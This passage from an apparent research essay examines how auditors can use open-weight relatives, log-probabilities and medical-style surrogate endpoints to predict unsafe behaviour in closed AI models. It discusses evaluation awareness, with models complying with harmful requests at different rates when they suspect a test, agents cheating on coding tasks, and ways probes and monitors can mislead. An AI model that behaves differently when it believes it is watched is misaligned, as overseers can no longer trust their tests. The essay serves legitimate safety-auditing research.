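Two competent models give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Plotting one model's log-odds against the other's therefore gives two distant clusters of prompts, and a straight line through both fits well even if the models' log-odds are unrelated within each cluster. The 0.718 mostly measures agreement about the answer. Within one cluster, prediction fidelity measures whether the models are more confident on the same prompts, and often they are not. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the gap between the clusters largely cancels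 out.

The two measures are therefore not on a common scale, so the fall from 0.718 to 0.451 doesn't measure how often models give the same answer for different reasons. The last two rows also need caution, because keeping only prompts that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower a correlation. The attribution figures are low even without the comparison, since an r² of 0.45, or even 0.56, leaves about half the variation in the target's attributions unexplained.

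In a workshop abstract, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over findings about mechanisms. The later version keeps only "insufficient", which fits these results better. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing between candidate relatives. It ranked the 55 pairs in nearly the same order as attribution fidelity did (rank correlation 0.94).

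### Where Qwen could explain GPT-4o

An open model can be a good guide to the target on some prompts even when their average agreement doesn't show it. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts using Qwen 2.5 14B as the relative and GPT-4o as the target. For each prompt, they found the passage sentence that most supported Qwen's answer and recorded how far the log-odds for that answer fell without that sentence. They call this drop the model's support. An auditor can calculate it using only the open model, before sending anything to the target.

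Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence on 82% of prompts in the third with the most support, and on 47% of the rest. In that top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time, so much of Qwen's success there required no model. Results were similar for the other five hosted targets, and when Llama 3.1 8B was the relative. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which the two models would agree. Their top sentences matched 57% of the time on its most confident third and 61% on the others.

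Qwen answered "true" on more than 80% of the favourable prompts. A single sentence often states that something is true, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal.

The results were also poor in the cases that matter most to an auditor. When the target got a favourable prompt wrong and Qwen got it right, the top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time. So if the target acts unsafely where the relative doesn't, the relative is unlikely to show which part of the prompt was responsible.

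### A more favourable result

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from small open models kept over 90% of the fidelity of explanations from GPT-4o itself. The paper used LIME and Kernel SHAP, which query a model on about 1,000 altered versions of a prompt and fit a simple formula that predicts the model's answers from which parts of the prompt remain. Fidelity is the share of altered prompts for which the formula correctly predicts GPT-4o's answer. On film-review sentiment, formulas fitted to GPT-4o's own answers scored 91.7%, and those fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B's answers scored 89.6%. On exam questions, the scores were 88.0% and 80.8%.

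This is a looser test than attribution fidelity because it ignores changes in the log-odds that don't change the answer. In the Lake Aster example, both models still favour "true" after every deletion, so a formula that attributes the answer to the timetable and one that attributes it to the festival could both predict all those answers. Liu and colleagues also use an open model's explanation only where that model gives the same answer as the target.

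The looser test is adequate for some purposes, such as finding misleading examples in a prompt. The researchers planted such examples in GPT-4o's prompts, then used explanations to identify and remove them. Accuracy on one sentiment task recovered to 94.0% with an open model's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own. An auditor who wants to know why a target model behaves safely needs the stricter test.

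### What deletion tests can say about test awareness

In the running example, the auditor changes the framing of a prompt to see whether the target acts less safely. This is closer to rewriting the instructions than to deleting evidence. Chlenski and colleagues also tested rewritten instructions, replacing the usual ones with ten alternatives on 400 prompts from ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another. The models' log-odds under the new instructions had a mean r² of 0.480, but the *shifts* in log-odds that the new instructions caused had a mean r² of only 0.092. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was 0.840 for the log-odds but only 0.095 for the shifts.

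ANLI may explain much of the low figure, since sentence deletions on the same set gave a median of only 0.145. Also, the new instructions were meant to improve accuracy and didn't suggest that the model was being tested. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that two models that usually give the same answers will react alike to a line about being tested.

Even perfect agreement on attributions wouldn't show whether awareness of being tested (M) affects the target's behaviour. The two invented targets have identical attributions, because deleting the test-like line would raise the unsafe rate from 7% to 17% in both, but M affects behaviour in only one of them.

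Deletion tests are therefore better at ruling out relatives than at approving them. If the relative and the target react to different parts of the prompt, the auditor has reason to doubt that they share a mechanism, but their mechanisms could still differ even if they react to the same parts. Chlenski and colleagues deleted text rather than patching activations, and they warn that deletions may not be appropriate for claims about circuits.

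Their study also covers only short answers from a fixed list. An agent that cheats on a programming task writes thousands of tokens, and no single pair of log-probabilities represents the decision to cheat. The auditor could ask the model to choose between "exploit the flaw" and "report it" and measure the log-odds, but a model may choose one option when asked and the other during a real task.

### Interfaces are withdrawing log-probabilities

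Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Users have since reported losing them. A post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes log-probability requests to two Gemini 3 models that worked one day and returned an error the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

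OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists log-probabilities as unsupported. Chlenski and colleagues excluded the GPT-5 family for lack of log-probabilities, but users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported getting some from versions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, apparently with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who use OpenAI's software with Claude, says that Anthropic's interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves the field empty.

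Auditors therefore can't measure attribution fidelity this way on GPT-6.2 or Claude, and perhaps not on the newest Gemini models. Results from older models may not apply to these models.

Where log-probabilities are available, they are often incomplete. The hosted models in the Chlenski study returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so "false" could be missing when a model was nearly certain of "true". The researchers excluded such cases and found a median attribution fidelity of 0.404 between open and hosted models. When they instead replaced the missing values with an extreme value, the median dropped to 0.165. Auditors should report how many values were missing and how they handled them.

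Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. Five repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results, but their attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from a run about two months earlier. The auditor should therefore test the relative and the target at about the same time and record the dates.

### Working from text alone

Without log-probabilities, an auditor can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. If a share *p* of *n* answers are "true", the estimated log-odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), with a standard error of about

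1 / √(*n p*(1 − *p*))

The auditor needs 400 samples to estimate the log-odds with a standard error of 0.1 when *p* is 50%, but about 10,000 when *p* is 99%. On some BoolQ prompts, GPT-4.1's log-odds exceed 30, so the other answer has a probability of less than one in ten trillion, which is too small to measure by sampling.

Some interfaces hide rare answers completely. Anthropic fixes a setting called top_p at 0.99 for Claude 4.7 and later models. With this setting, a model chooses each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%. Suppose the target in the Lake Aster example had this limit. With the full prompt, "true" has a probability of 99.3%, so "false" would never appear. "False" would appear in about 1.6% of answers if the auditor deleted the timetable, and in 14% if they deleted the festival. A hundred samples of each version would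 probably show that the festival matters, but no number of samples would show the small effect of the sentence about the lake's location.

Sampling costs far more than reading log-probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* lists that older model at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. If each BoolQ call used 300 input tokens and 5 output tokens, one run of the whole deletion test would cost about $18. Repeating every call 400 times would cost about $7,300, or over $90,000 if the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer. Using only 100 prompts, still with 400 repeats but no reasoning, would cost about $220.

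For longer outputs, the auditor needs to turn text into a number. Liu and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar in meaning each new answer was to the original one. This works with any interface, but the similarity score can drop because of a harmless change in wording as well as a change in behavior. For a safety claim, it is better to have a judge mark each run as safe or unsafe and to compare the rates.

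To measure the difference between the target's 7% and 17% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 880 runs with each framing. If each agent run used 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, the 1,760 runs would cost about $430 at GPT-5.2's prices. To find out which of 20 sentences in the prompt matters, the auditor would need 21 versions of the prompt, or about 18,500 runs, costing around $4,500.

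An open relative can reduce that number. The auditor runs all 21 versions on the relative, picks the sentence whose deletion has the largest effect, and tests only that deletion on the target, which brings the target's cost back to about $430. If the target's unsafe rate changes, the auditor has measured the effect directly in the target. If it doesn't change, another sentence may still matter, and the auditor has to pay to test more deletions to find out.

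## Validating an internal measure as a stand-in for behaviour

An auditor with an open-weight relative may want to measure an internal score instead of the behaviour itself. If an unsafe act happens once in 1,000 runs, estimating its rate accurately takes many thousands of runs, while a probe for test awareness gives a score on every run. If changes in the score reliably predicted changes in behaviour, the auditor could test many interventions with fewer runs for each.

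Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. They call a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest a surrogate endpoint. Yellow fever isn't endemic to Europe, for example, so researchers can't learn much there by counting infections among vaccinated people. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can measure antibodies instead. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but they can also make treatments look better than they are. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstated benefits by more than 40%, though the uncertainty ranged from 5% to about 100%.

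Below, T is a treatment, S is the surrogate and Y is the final outcome. (In the selection diagrams, S instead marked a difference between two systems.) For the auditor, T is an intervention on a model, S is the internal score and Y is an unsafe act.

### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions:

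1. The treatment affects the final outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment no longer has a significant effect on the outcome.

The last condition is the demanding one. In its ideal form it is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

so for someone who knows a patient's surrogate value, learning whether the patient took the drug doesn't change the expected outcome.

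The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials showed the danger of relying on correlation alone. Certain irregular heartbeats are strongly correlated with death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In trials reported in 1989 and 1992, the drugs suppressed the arrhythmias but increased deaths from arrhythmia (Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023, *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*). Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, cite an estimate by Moore that one such drug, Tambocor, killed over 50,000 people. Condition 4 can't have held for these drugs. If it had, patients with fewer arrhythmias would have died less often whether or not they took a drug, and the drugs would have saved lives.

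*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The requirement can also be too easy to pass, because a small trial may have too little data to detect a remaining effect.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Since few surrogates capture a treatment's whole effect, statisticians also estimate how much of it they capture. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

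PE = 1 − β_S / β

Suppose steering raises a model's unsafe rate by 20 percentage points overall, but by only 5 points when the auditor compares runs with equal scores. The score then explains 1 − 5/20, or 75%, of the effect.

One weakness of this measure is that a drug can affect the final outcome by routes that don't pass through the surrogate, as the diabetes drug rosiglitazone illustrates. American regulators approved it in 1999 and European regulators in 2000 because it improved blood glucose. Ciani and colleagues report that about ten years later, pooled trials and RECORD, a trial that followed 4,447 patients for six years, showed that the drug did not reduce cardiovascular risk. It increased hospital admissions for heart failure and may have increased heart attacks, and it left the European market in 2010.

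When such a route works against the effect through the surrogate, the proportion explained can fall outside 0–100%. Suppose a drug does 10 units of good by lowering glucose and 8 units of harm by another route. The total effect is 2, the effect after adjusting for glucose is −8, and the proportion explained is 1 − (−8/2), or 500%. If the harm were 10 units, the total effect would be zero and the proportion would be undefined.

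The adjustment is also open to doubt. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites Pearl's point that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value differs from fixing the value by experiment. Patients with equal values may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. In an open model, an auditor can avoid this problem by fixing the internal state.

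### Sorting individuals by how they would respond

Principal stratification, a method due to Frangakis and Rubin, avoids adjusting for the surrogate. It sorts people by the pair (S⁰, S¹), the surrogate values they would have without and with the treatment. This pair doesn't depend on which treatment a person actually gets, so comparing treated and untreated people within a group is fair. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* gives two requirements. The first, causal necessity, is that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate. On average, this means that

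E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S¹ = S⁰] = 0

The second is that the surrogate must predict the outcome well in future trials.

The cancer drug bevacizumab shows why causal necessity isn't enough. In 2008 American regulators approved it for a type of advanced breast cancer because adding it to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's progression by 5.9 months. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, report that later studies found no improvement in survival or quality of life and substantially more side effects, and that the approval ended in 2011. Causal necessity concerns only patients whose progression the drug leaves unchanged, but bevacizumab failed because delaying progression did not lengthen patients' lives. Yin and colleagues cite Pearl and Bareinboim's counterexamples of a surrogate that meets the criterion but predicts nothing useful and another that predicts well without meeting it.

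Doctors can't do this sorting, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that even a randomised trial leaves the relationship between a patient's two possible results unknown. They therefore look for conclusions that hold under every relationship they consider plausible. But the auditor of an open model can get both results for every prompt by running it twice with the same random seed, once with the intervention and once without. The auditor can then check whether the intervention changes behaviour on prompts where it doesn't change the score.

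### Association between patients and between trials

A researcher can apply all these criteria within one trial, but regulators need to predict the effect of the next treatment. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, therefore ask two separate questions. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. If *a* is the effect on the surrogate in each trial and *b* is the effect on the outcome, the usual measure of trial-level surrogacy is

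R²_trial = Cov(*a*, *b*)² / (Var(*a*) · Var(*b*))

Some breast cancer patients receive drugs before surgery, and they have a complete response if pathologists then find no remaining invasive cancer. This measure passes the first test but fails the second. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, discussed by Buyse and colleagues, patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of those without one (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events. Twelve trials of quite different treatments can't measure this precisely, but even the upper end of the confidence interval (0 to 25%) is low. For survival, Kemp and Prasad give an R² of 0.24.

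Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations for such gaps. The treatment may affect survival directly. Patients with milder disease may do well on both measures whatever drug they take, so the measures correlate even if improving one with a drug doesn't improve the other. Or doctors may respond to the surrogate, for instance by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, which can make survival similar even if the first drug was less effective. The third could happen in AI too. If a developer installs a monitor that reads a model's activations and blocks suspicious runs, a worse score on the internal measure may no longer lead to more harm.

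Most evidence about probes, including the correlation Heidari and colleagues measured, is at the individual level, so it can't show that interventions that lower a probe's reading also change behaviour.

### Levels of evidence and thresholds

Agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a treatment grade surrogates on a three-level scale, with level 1 the strongest. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, set it out for medicine, and it has a natural counterpart for internal scores:

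| Level | In medicine | For an internal score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The surrogate plausibly lies on the path from disease to outcome | The score plausibly reflects a state that influences behaviour |
| 2 | Patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes | Runs with better scores contain fewer unsafe acts |
| 1 | In randomised trials, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome | Across models and interventions, changes in the score predict changes in the unsafe rate |

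Level 1 evidence has to come from trials of the same disease and class of treatment. Similarly, an auditor's evidence may fall below level 1 if the auditor uses a result from steering to draw conclusions about fine-tuning.

Kemp and Prasad summarise the thresholds that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets for the trial-level correlation R. The institute considers a surrogate valid if the *lower* limit of the 95% confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, invalid if the *upper* limit is at most 0.7, and unclear otherwise. These thresholds apply to R, not R², so a correlation of 0.7 means the surrogate explains only 49% of the variation. Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful.

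Few cancer surrogates do well by this standard. In a review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, 52% had an R of 0.7 or less and 23% had an R of at least 0.85. The reviewers used only the central estimates, which is more lenient than the German rule. Of 55 cancer approvals that American regulators based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, 36 had no trial-level validation study.

The width of a confidence interval depends on what counts as one observation. In *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues (2024) compared treatment effects on progression and survival in 21 comparisons with 8,065 patients. They report an R of 0.75 with a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.76, which is what the standard formula gives if each patient is an observation. A trial-level claim should instead use the 21 comparisons as observations, and the interval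 then runs from about 0.47 to 0.89. Both intervals leave the surrogate's validity unclear, but the narrow one makes the relationship look far better established than it is. Auditors could easily make the same mistake by counting a million runs of eight models as a million observations.

### Surrogates that have worked

Disease-free survival after surgery for colon cancer is one of the best-validated surrogates. In 15 trials, treatment effects on disease-free survival explained 90% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Part of this agreement is built in, because a death counts as an event in both measures. For chronic kidney disease, Taylor and colleagues compared treatment effects on the rate at which kidneys lose filtering capacity with effects on kidney failure and related outcomes, and report an R² of 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00). A patient can't reach kidney failure without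 losing filtering capacity, so treatments have little opportunity to affect kidney failure without affecting the surrogate.

Blood pressure is a long-established surrogate for strokes, heart disease and cardiovascular death. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that measured blood pressure two months after treatment began, when few strokes would yet have occurred. But how valid blood pressure is as a surrogate may depend on the drug. Yin and colleagues mention a study linking one class of blood-pressure drugs, calcium channel blockers, to more heart attacks, though it compared existing patients rather than assigning treatments at random, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Similarly, cholesterol predicts the benefit of statins better than that of fibrates,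 another class of cholesterol-lowering drug.

A valid surrogate can also stop being a good predictor. When doctors had few treatments for advanced colorectal cancer after the first one failed, a treatment's effect on progression explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more follow-up treatments had become available, it explained 46%. Similarly, an internal score validated on one generation of models needs to be validated again on the next.

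The strongest of these surrogates are close to the final outcome, whereas a probe reading from a middle layer is usually much further from the behaviour it is meant to predict, with many layers and perhaps thousands of tokens in between.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Some statisticians also use the term when a better surrogate is only correlated with a better outcome. The paradox can arise in three ways.

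The treatment may have a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate and outweighs the benefit. For example, an intervention that makes a model more aware of tests might also weaken its ability to refuse.

The correlation between test awareness and safe behaviour may come from confounding, as when openly dangerous requests make a model both suspect a test and refuse. If awareness itself makes the model slightly less safe, an intervention that increases it will increase unsafe acts despite the correlation.

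The third route is the least obvious, because it can occur even when the treatment acts only through the surrogate and the surrogate helps on average. The treatment may improve the surrogate in individuals for whom it hardly matters and worsen it in those for whom it matters a lot. Yin and colleagues reproduce an example by Chen and colleagues about heart-rhythm drugs, with invented numbers:

| | Group A (30% of patients) | Group B (70% of patients) |
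|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Arrhythmia suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if not suppressed | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if suppressed | 98% | 99% |

Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with suppressed arrhythmias by 62 percentage points, and suppression raises survival by 30 points. But nearly all the gain in suppression is in group B, where suppression adds only one point to survival. In group A, where survival depends on suppression, the drug makes suppression less common. Survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%.

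Yin and colleagues look for a condition that rules this out when researchers know the surrogate's average effect on the outcome but have no outcome data for the new treatment. They assume that treatment is random and acts only through the surrogate. Call the surrogate's average effect γ, and let 1 stand for a good result and 0 for a bad one. The treatment can't be harmful if

γ > P(S = 0 | T = 1) + P(S = 1, Y = 1 | T = 0)

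With the treatment, survival is at least what it would be if everyone had a good surrogate, minus the share of treated patients who don't have one. Without the treatment, survival is at most what it would be if everyone had a bad surrogate, plus the share of untreated patients who have a good surrogate and survive. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that the treatment raises survival by at least γ minus the two terms on the right. In the example, those terms are 7% and 30.2%. Their sum, 37.2%, is larger than γ, which is 30.1%, so the condition fails, as it should. Yin and colleagues also give a second sufficient threshold, and prove that if γ exceeds neither threshold, the same data could have come from a harmful treatment.

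This condition is too strict to be very useful for safety audits. In the running example, switching awareness (M) on lowers the unsafe rate from 25% to 5%, so γ is 20%. Suppose a new line in the prompt raises the share of runs with M on from 40% to 90%. The first term is 10%. The second is the share of runs without the line that are both aware and safe, which is 0.4 × 95%, or 38%. The total is 48%, far above γ. The second term tends to be large whenever a model is safe most of the time.

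Paired runs offer a more practical check. An intervention can't increase unsafe behaviour if it affects behaviour only through the score, it doesn't worsen the score on any prompt, and a better score doesn't worsen behaviour on any prompt. The auditor can run a large sample of prompts through an open model, with and without the intervention, and look for exceptions.

### A regression across models

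To get level 1 evidence, the auditor needs an equivalent of a clinical trial. The obvious candidate is a model paired with an intervention. The runs correspond to patients, and the auditor assigns the intervention to half of them at random. Each model-intervention pair then contributes one data point, made up of the change in the internal score and the change in the unsafe rate.

Suppose the auditor reduces test awareness in eight open models by various amounts, with these invented results:

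| Fall in awareness score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in unsafe rate (points) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 13 | 19 | 18 |

The best-fitting line is

rise = 0.39 + 0.236 × fall

and R² is 0.93. This looks excellent, but R is 0.96 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99. The lower limit is below 0.85, so by the German rule the score's validity is still unclear.

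For a ninth model whose score falls by 50, the line predicts a rise of 12.2 points. The auditor also needs a prediction interval, which is

prediction ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)²)

*n* is 8, *x* is 50, x̄ is the average fall of 45, and *s* is 1.76, the typical distance of the points from the line. The multiplier *t* is 2.45 for a 95% interval with *n* − 2 = 6 degrees of freedom. This gives a prediction interval of 7.6 to 16.8 points. Leaving out the first 1 under the square root gives the confidence interval for the *average* rise over many such models, which is only 10.6 to 13.7 points. Hughes and colleagues recommend prediction intervals for surrogates because the purpose is to predict the effect in a new trial. The auditor also wants to know about one new model, so the wider interval is relevant.

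The same formula gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate that predicts any effect on the outcome. In this example, the lower end of the prediction interval rises above zero when the score falls by about 19. If an intervention lowers the score by 15, the auditor can't conclude that the unsafe rate will rise at all. Kemp and Prasad warn that researchers who try many thresholds may find one that looks reliable by chance, so the auditor should choose the calculation method beforehand.

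These calculations treat the eight models as independent. If they come from only three families, and models within a family behave almost identically, there are effectively three observations. That leaves one degree of freedom and raises *t* from 2.45 to 12.7. Even with the same line and the same scatter, the interval for a fall of 50 would run from about −14 to 38 points, and no fall in the score, however large, would predict an effect. With five independent families, *t* would be 3.18. Adding a fourth family would therefore help much more than adding a ninth model from the first three.

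The choice of score can also create false confidence. An auditor can extract thousands of directions and features from a model, and with eight data points some will fit well by chance. Hughes and colleagues face the same problem with gene activity, where candidate markers can outnumber patients by several orders of magnitude. They select promising markers on one set of data and test the combination on another. An auditor could choose the score using some model families and fit the regression on the rest, though few auditors will have enough families to do both well.

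### How measurement error misleads

Errors in the auditor's estimates of the two changes can raise or lower R². Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten screening trials in which screening had no effect on either late-stage diagnoses or deaths. A regression of one estimated effect on the other still found a significant relationship in 94% of the sets. This happened because late-stage cancers cause most of the deaths, so a group that has fewer late-stage cancers by chance also tends to have fewer deaths.

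Long and colleagues then re-examined four real trials of ovarian cancer screening, in which other researchers had found a correlation of 0.99 between the two effects. The data from two of these trials were compatible with screening having no effect on either outcome.

An auditor risks the same error by measuring the score and the unsafe rate on the same runs. If one batch happens to have few suspicious-looking prompts, the model in that batch will probably both be less aware of being tested and act unsafely more often. Using separate runs for the two measurements makes this error much less likely.

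With separate runs, errors usually weaken the observed relationship instead. If a share κ of the variation in each set of estimates is real and the rest is noise, the observed R² tends towards

κ_S · κ_Y · R²

If κ is 0.8 for the score and 0.5 for the outcome, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. A low R² may therefore mean only that the auditor needs more runs per model.

### Trial-level surrogacy for AI evaluations

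That formula comes from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026), a Spotify paper that applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Companies often test a change, such as a new prompt, on a fixed set of tasks before trying it on users. Schultzberg asks when the result on those tasks is good enough to skip the A/B test, a randomised experiment on real users. Each product change is treated as a trial, with the task score as the surrogate and the effect on users as the outcome.

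Schultzberg uses two constructed cases to prove that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. In one, every change affects users entirely through the surrogate, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But the surrogate helps users under some changes and harms them under others, at random, so an improvement in it doesn't predict whether users will benefit. In the other, each change improves the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount through separate routes, so the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly even though none of the effect passes through it. A strong regression across models can therefore support an auditor's prediction about the unsafe rate, but it can't establish that the measured state causes the behaviour.

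Schultzberg uses past changes to derive a rule for new ones. A team releases a change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and otherwise runs the A/B test. In one invented example with an R² of 0.6, the team would release 14% of changes and drop 6%. The other 80% would still need an experiment, so even a fairly strong surrogate would replace only a fifth of direct tests in this example.

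Pooling different kinds of change can create a false relationship between a surrogate and an outcome. In Schultzberg's example, there are two classes of change, and the effects on the surrogate and the outcome are unrelated within each class. Both effects average −3 in one class and +3 in the other, and all the variances within classes are 1. Pooling the classes raises each variance to 10 and the covariance to 9, so R² is 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. An auditor could create a false relationship in the same way by pooling two model families that differ in both awareness and safety for unrelated reasons. The auditor should therefore define the class of models and interventions before seeing the results, and check that the slope is similar within each family.

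Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often they clicked. Across 183 tests, R² was only 0.023 after correction for noise. The rule would have required a rating gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline still needed an experiment. The weak relationship isn't surprising, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The example shows that the rule can reject a poor surrogate, but not that a good one exists for language models.

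A biased judge is a separate problem. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, an AI judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the changed system. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and collecting more data makes this estimate more precise without correcting it. Steering often makes a model's writing odd, so a judge might be less accurate on steered runs. The auditor can check this by having people label a sample of both steered and unsteered runs.

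### A closed model's score is missing

When a new clinical trial uses a validated surrogate, the researchers measure it in the new patients and use the regression to predict the final outcome. The auditor of a closed model can't calculate the score, because that requires the model's activations. So although the auditor knows the line in the toy regression, they can't place the target on it.

Unless someone can supply the target's score, the regression loses most of its value, despite its high R². If the auditor knows only that the target resembles the eight open models, the best prediction is their average rise of 11 points, with a 95% prediction interval of about −4 to 26. If the score were available and showed a fall of 50, the interval would narrow to 7.6 to 16.8.

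The auditor could predict the target's score from its relatives, but that adds another error. Suppose the predicted fall is 50 with a standard error of 15. Multiplying 15 by the slope of 0.236 adds 3.5 points of uncertainty to the unsafe rate, about twice the scatter around the line. The prediction interval widens to roughly 2 to 22 points. This interval still depends on the target following the same line as the open models, which is a transport assumption like those in the selection diagram. A masked-target test captures both sources of error, provided the auditor makes the prediction without reading the masked model's score.

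The auditor could instead choose a surrogate that the interface does return, such as how often the model mentions being tested. They would measure changes in that frequency and in the unsafe rate across many open models and interventions, fit the regression, and then measure the frequency in the closed model. Models often recognise tests without mentioning them, but this doesn't matter if changes in recognition and in mentions go together. However, a developer may have trained the closed model not to mention tests. The frequency could then stay near zero whatever the model recognised, and a regression fitted to models without that training would mispredict the change in the unsafe rate.

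## Two behaviours examined inside both open and closed models

A masked-target test uses an open model as the target because the auditor can examine its internals afterwards. For two behaviours, however, developers have published experiments inside their own closed models. These are evaluation awareness and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. For each, we can ask whether an auditor with only the open-model results would have predicted the direction, size and mechanism of the effect in the closed model.

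### Steering test awareness in open models

Researchers can increase or decrease a model's stated awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* cites figures from Abdelnabi and Salem, who steered QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The model showed this awareness in 17.8% of cases without steering, 58.0% when steered towards "test" and 0.8% when steered away from it.

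The effect on unsafe behaviour matters more for a safety claim. The same paper steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once and gave it 200 harmful requests. Steering changed the model's compliance rate by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions of the same size had no such effect. But the model became riskier when steered towards "evaluation" and safer when steered towards "deployment", the opposite of what the running example assumes.

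On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added instead that the situation was real. If these additions worked only by changing the models' awareness of being tested, they should have had opposite effects.

The kind of test a model thinks it is in may explain some of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests and sorted the runs by what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model refused in 35% of runs where it didn't mention a test, 43% where it described a test of its abilities (such as following instructions), and 80% where it described a test of its limits.

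When Zhuang and Aranguri steered the model towards "test", the share of aware runs that mentioned only a test of abilities rose from 29% to 57%, and the share that mentioned only a test of limits fell from 44% to 19%. Steering towards awareness could therefore make a model less cautious by changing which kind of test it thinks it is taking. That might explain the Llama result, though the study didn't include Llama. They also inserted sentences about each kind of test into the model's reasoning, and compliance differed by up to 22 points between the two kinds. However, the paper is inconsistent about which kind raised compliance, so this experiment supports only the claim that the kind of test matters.

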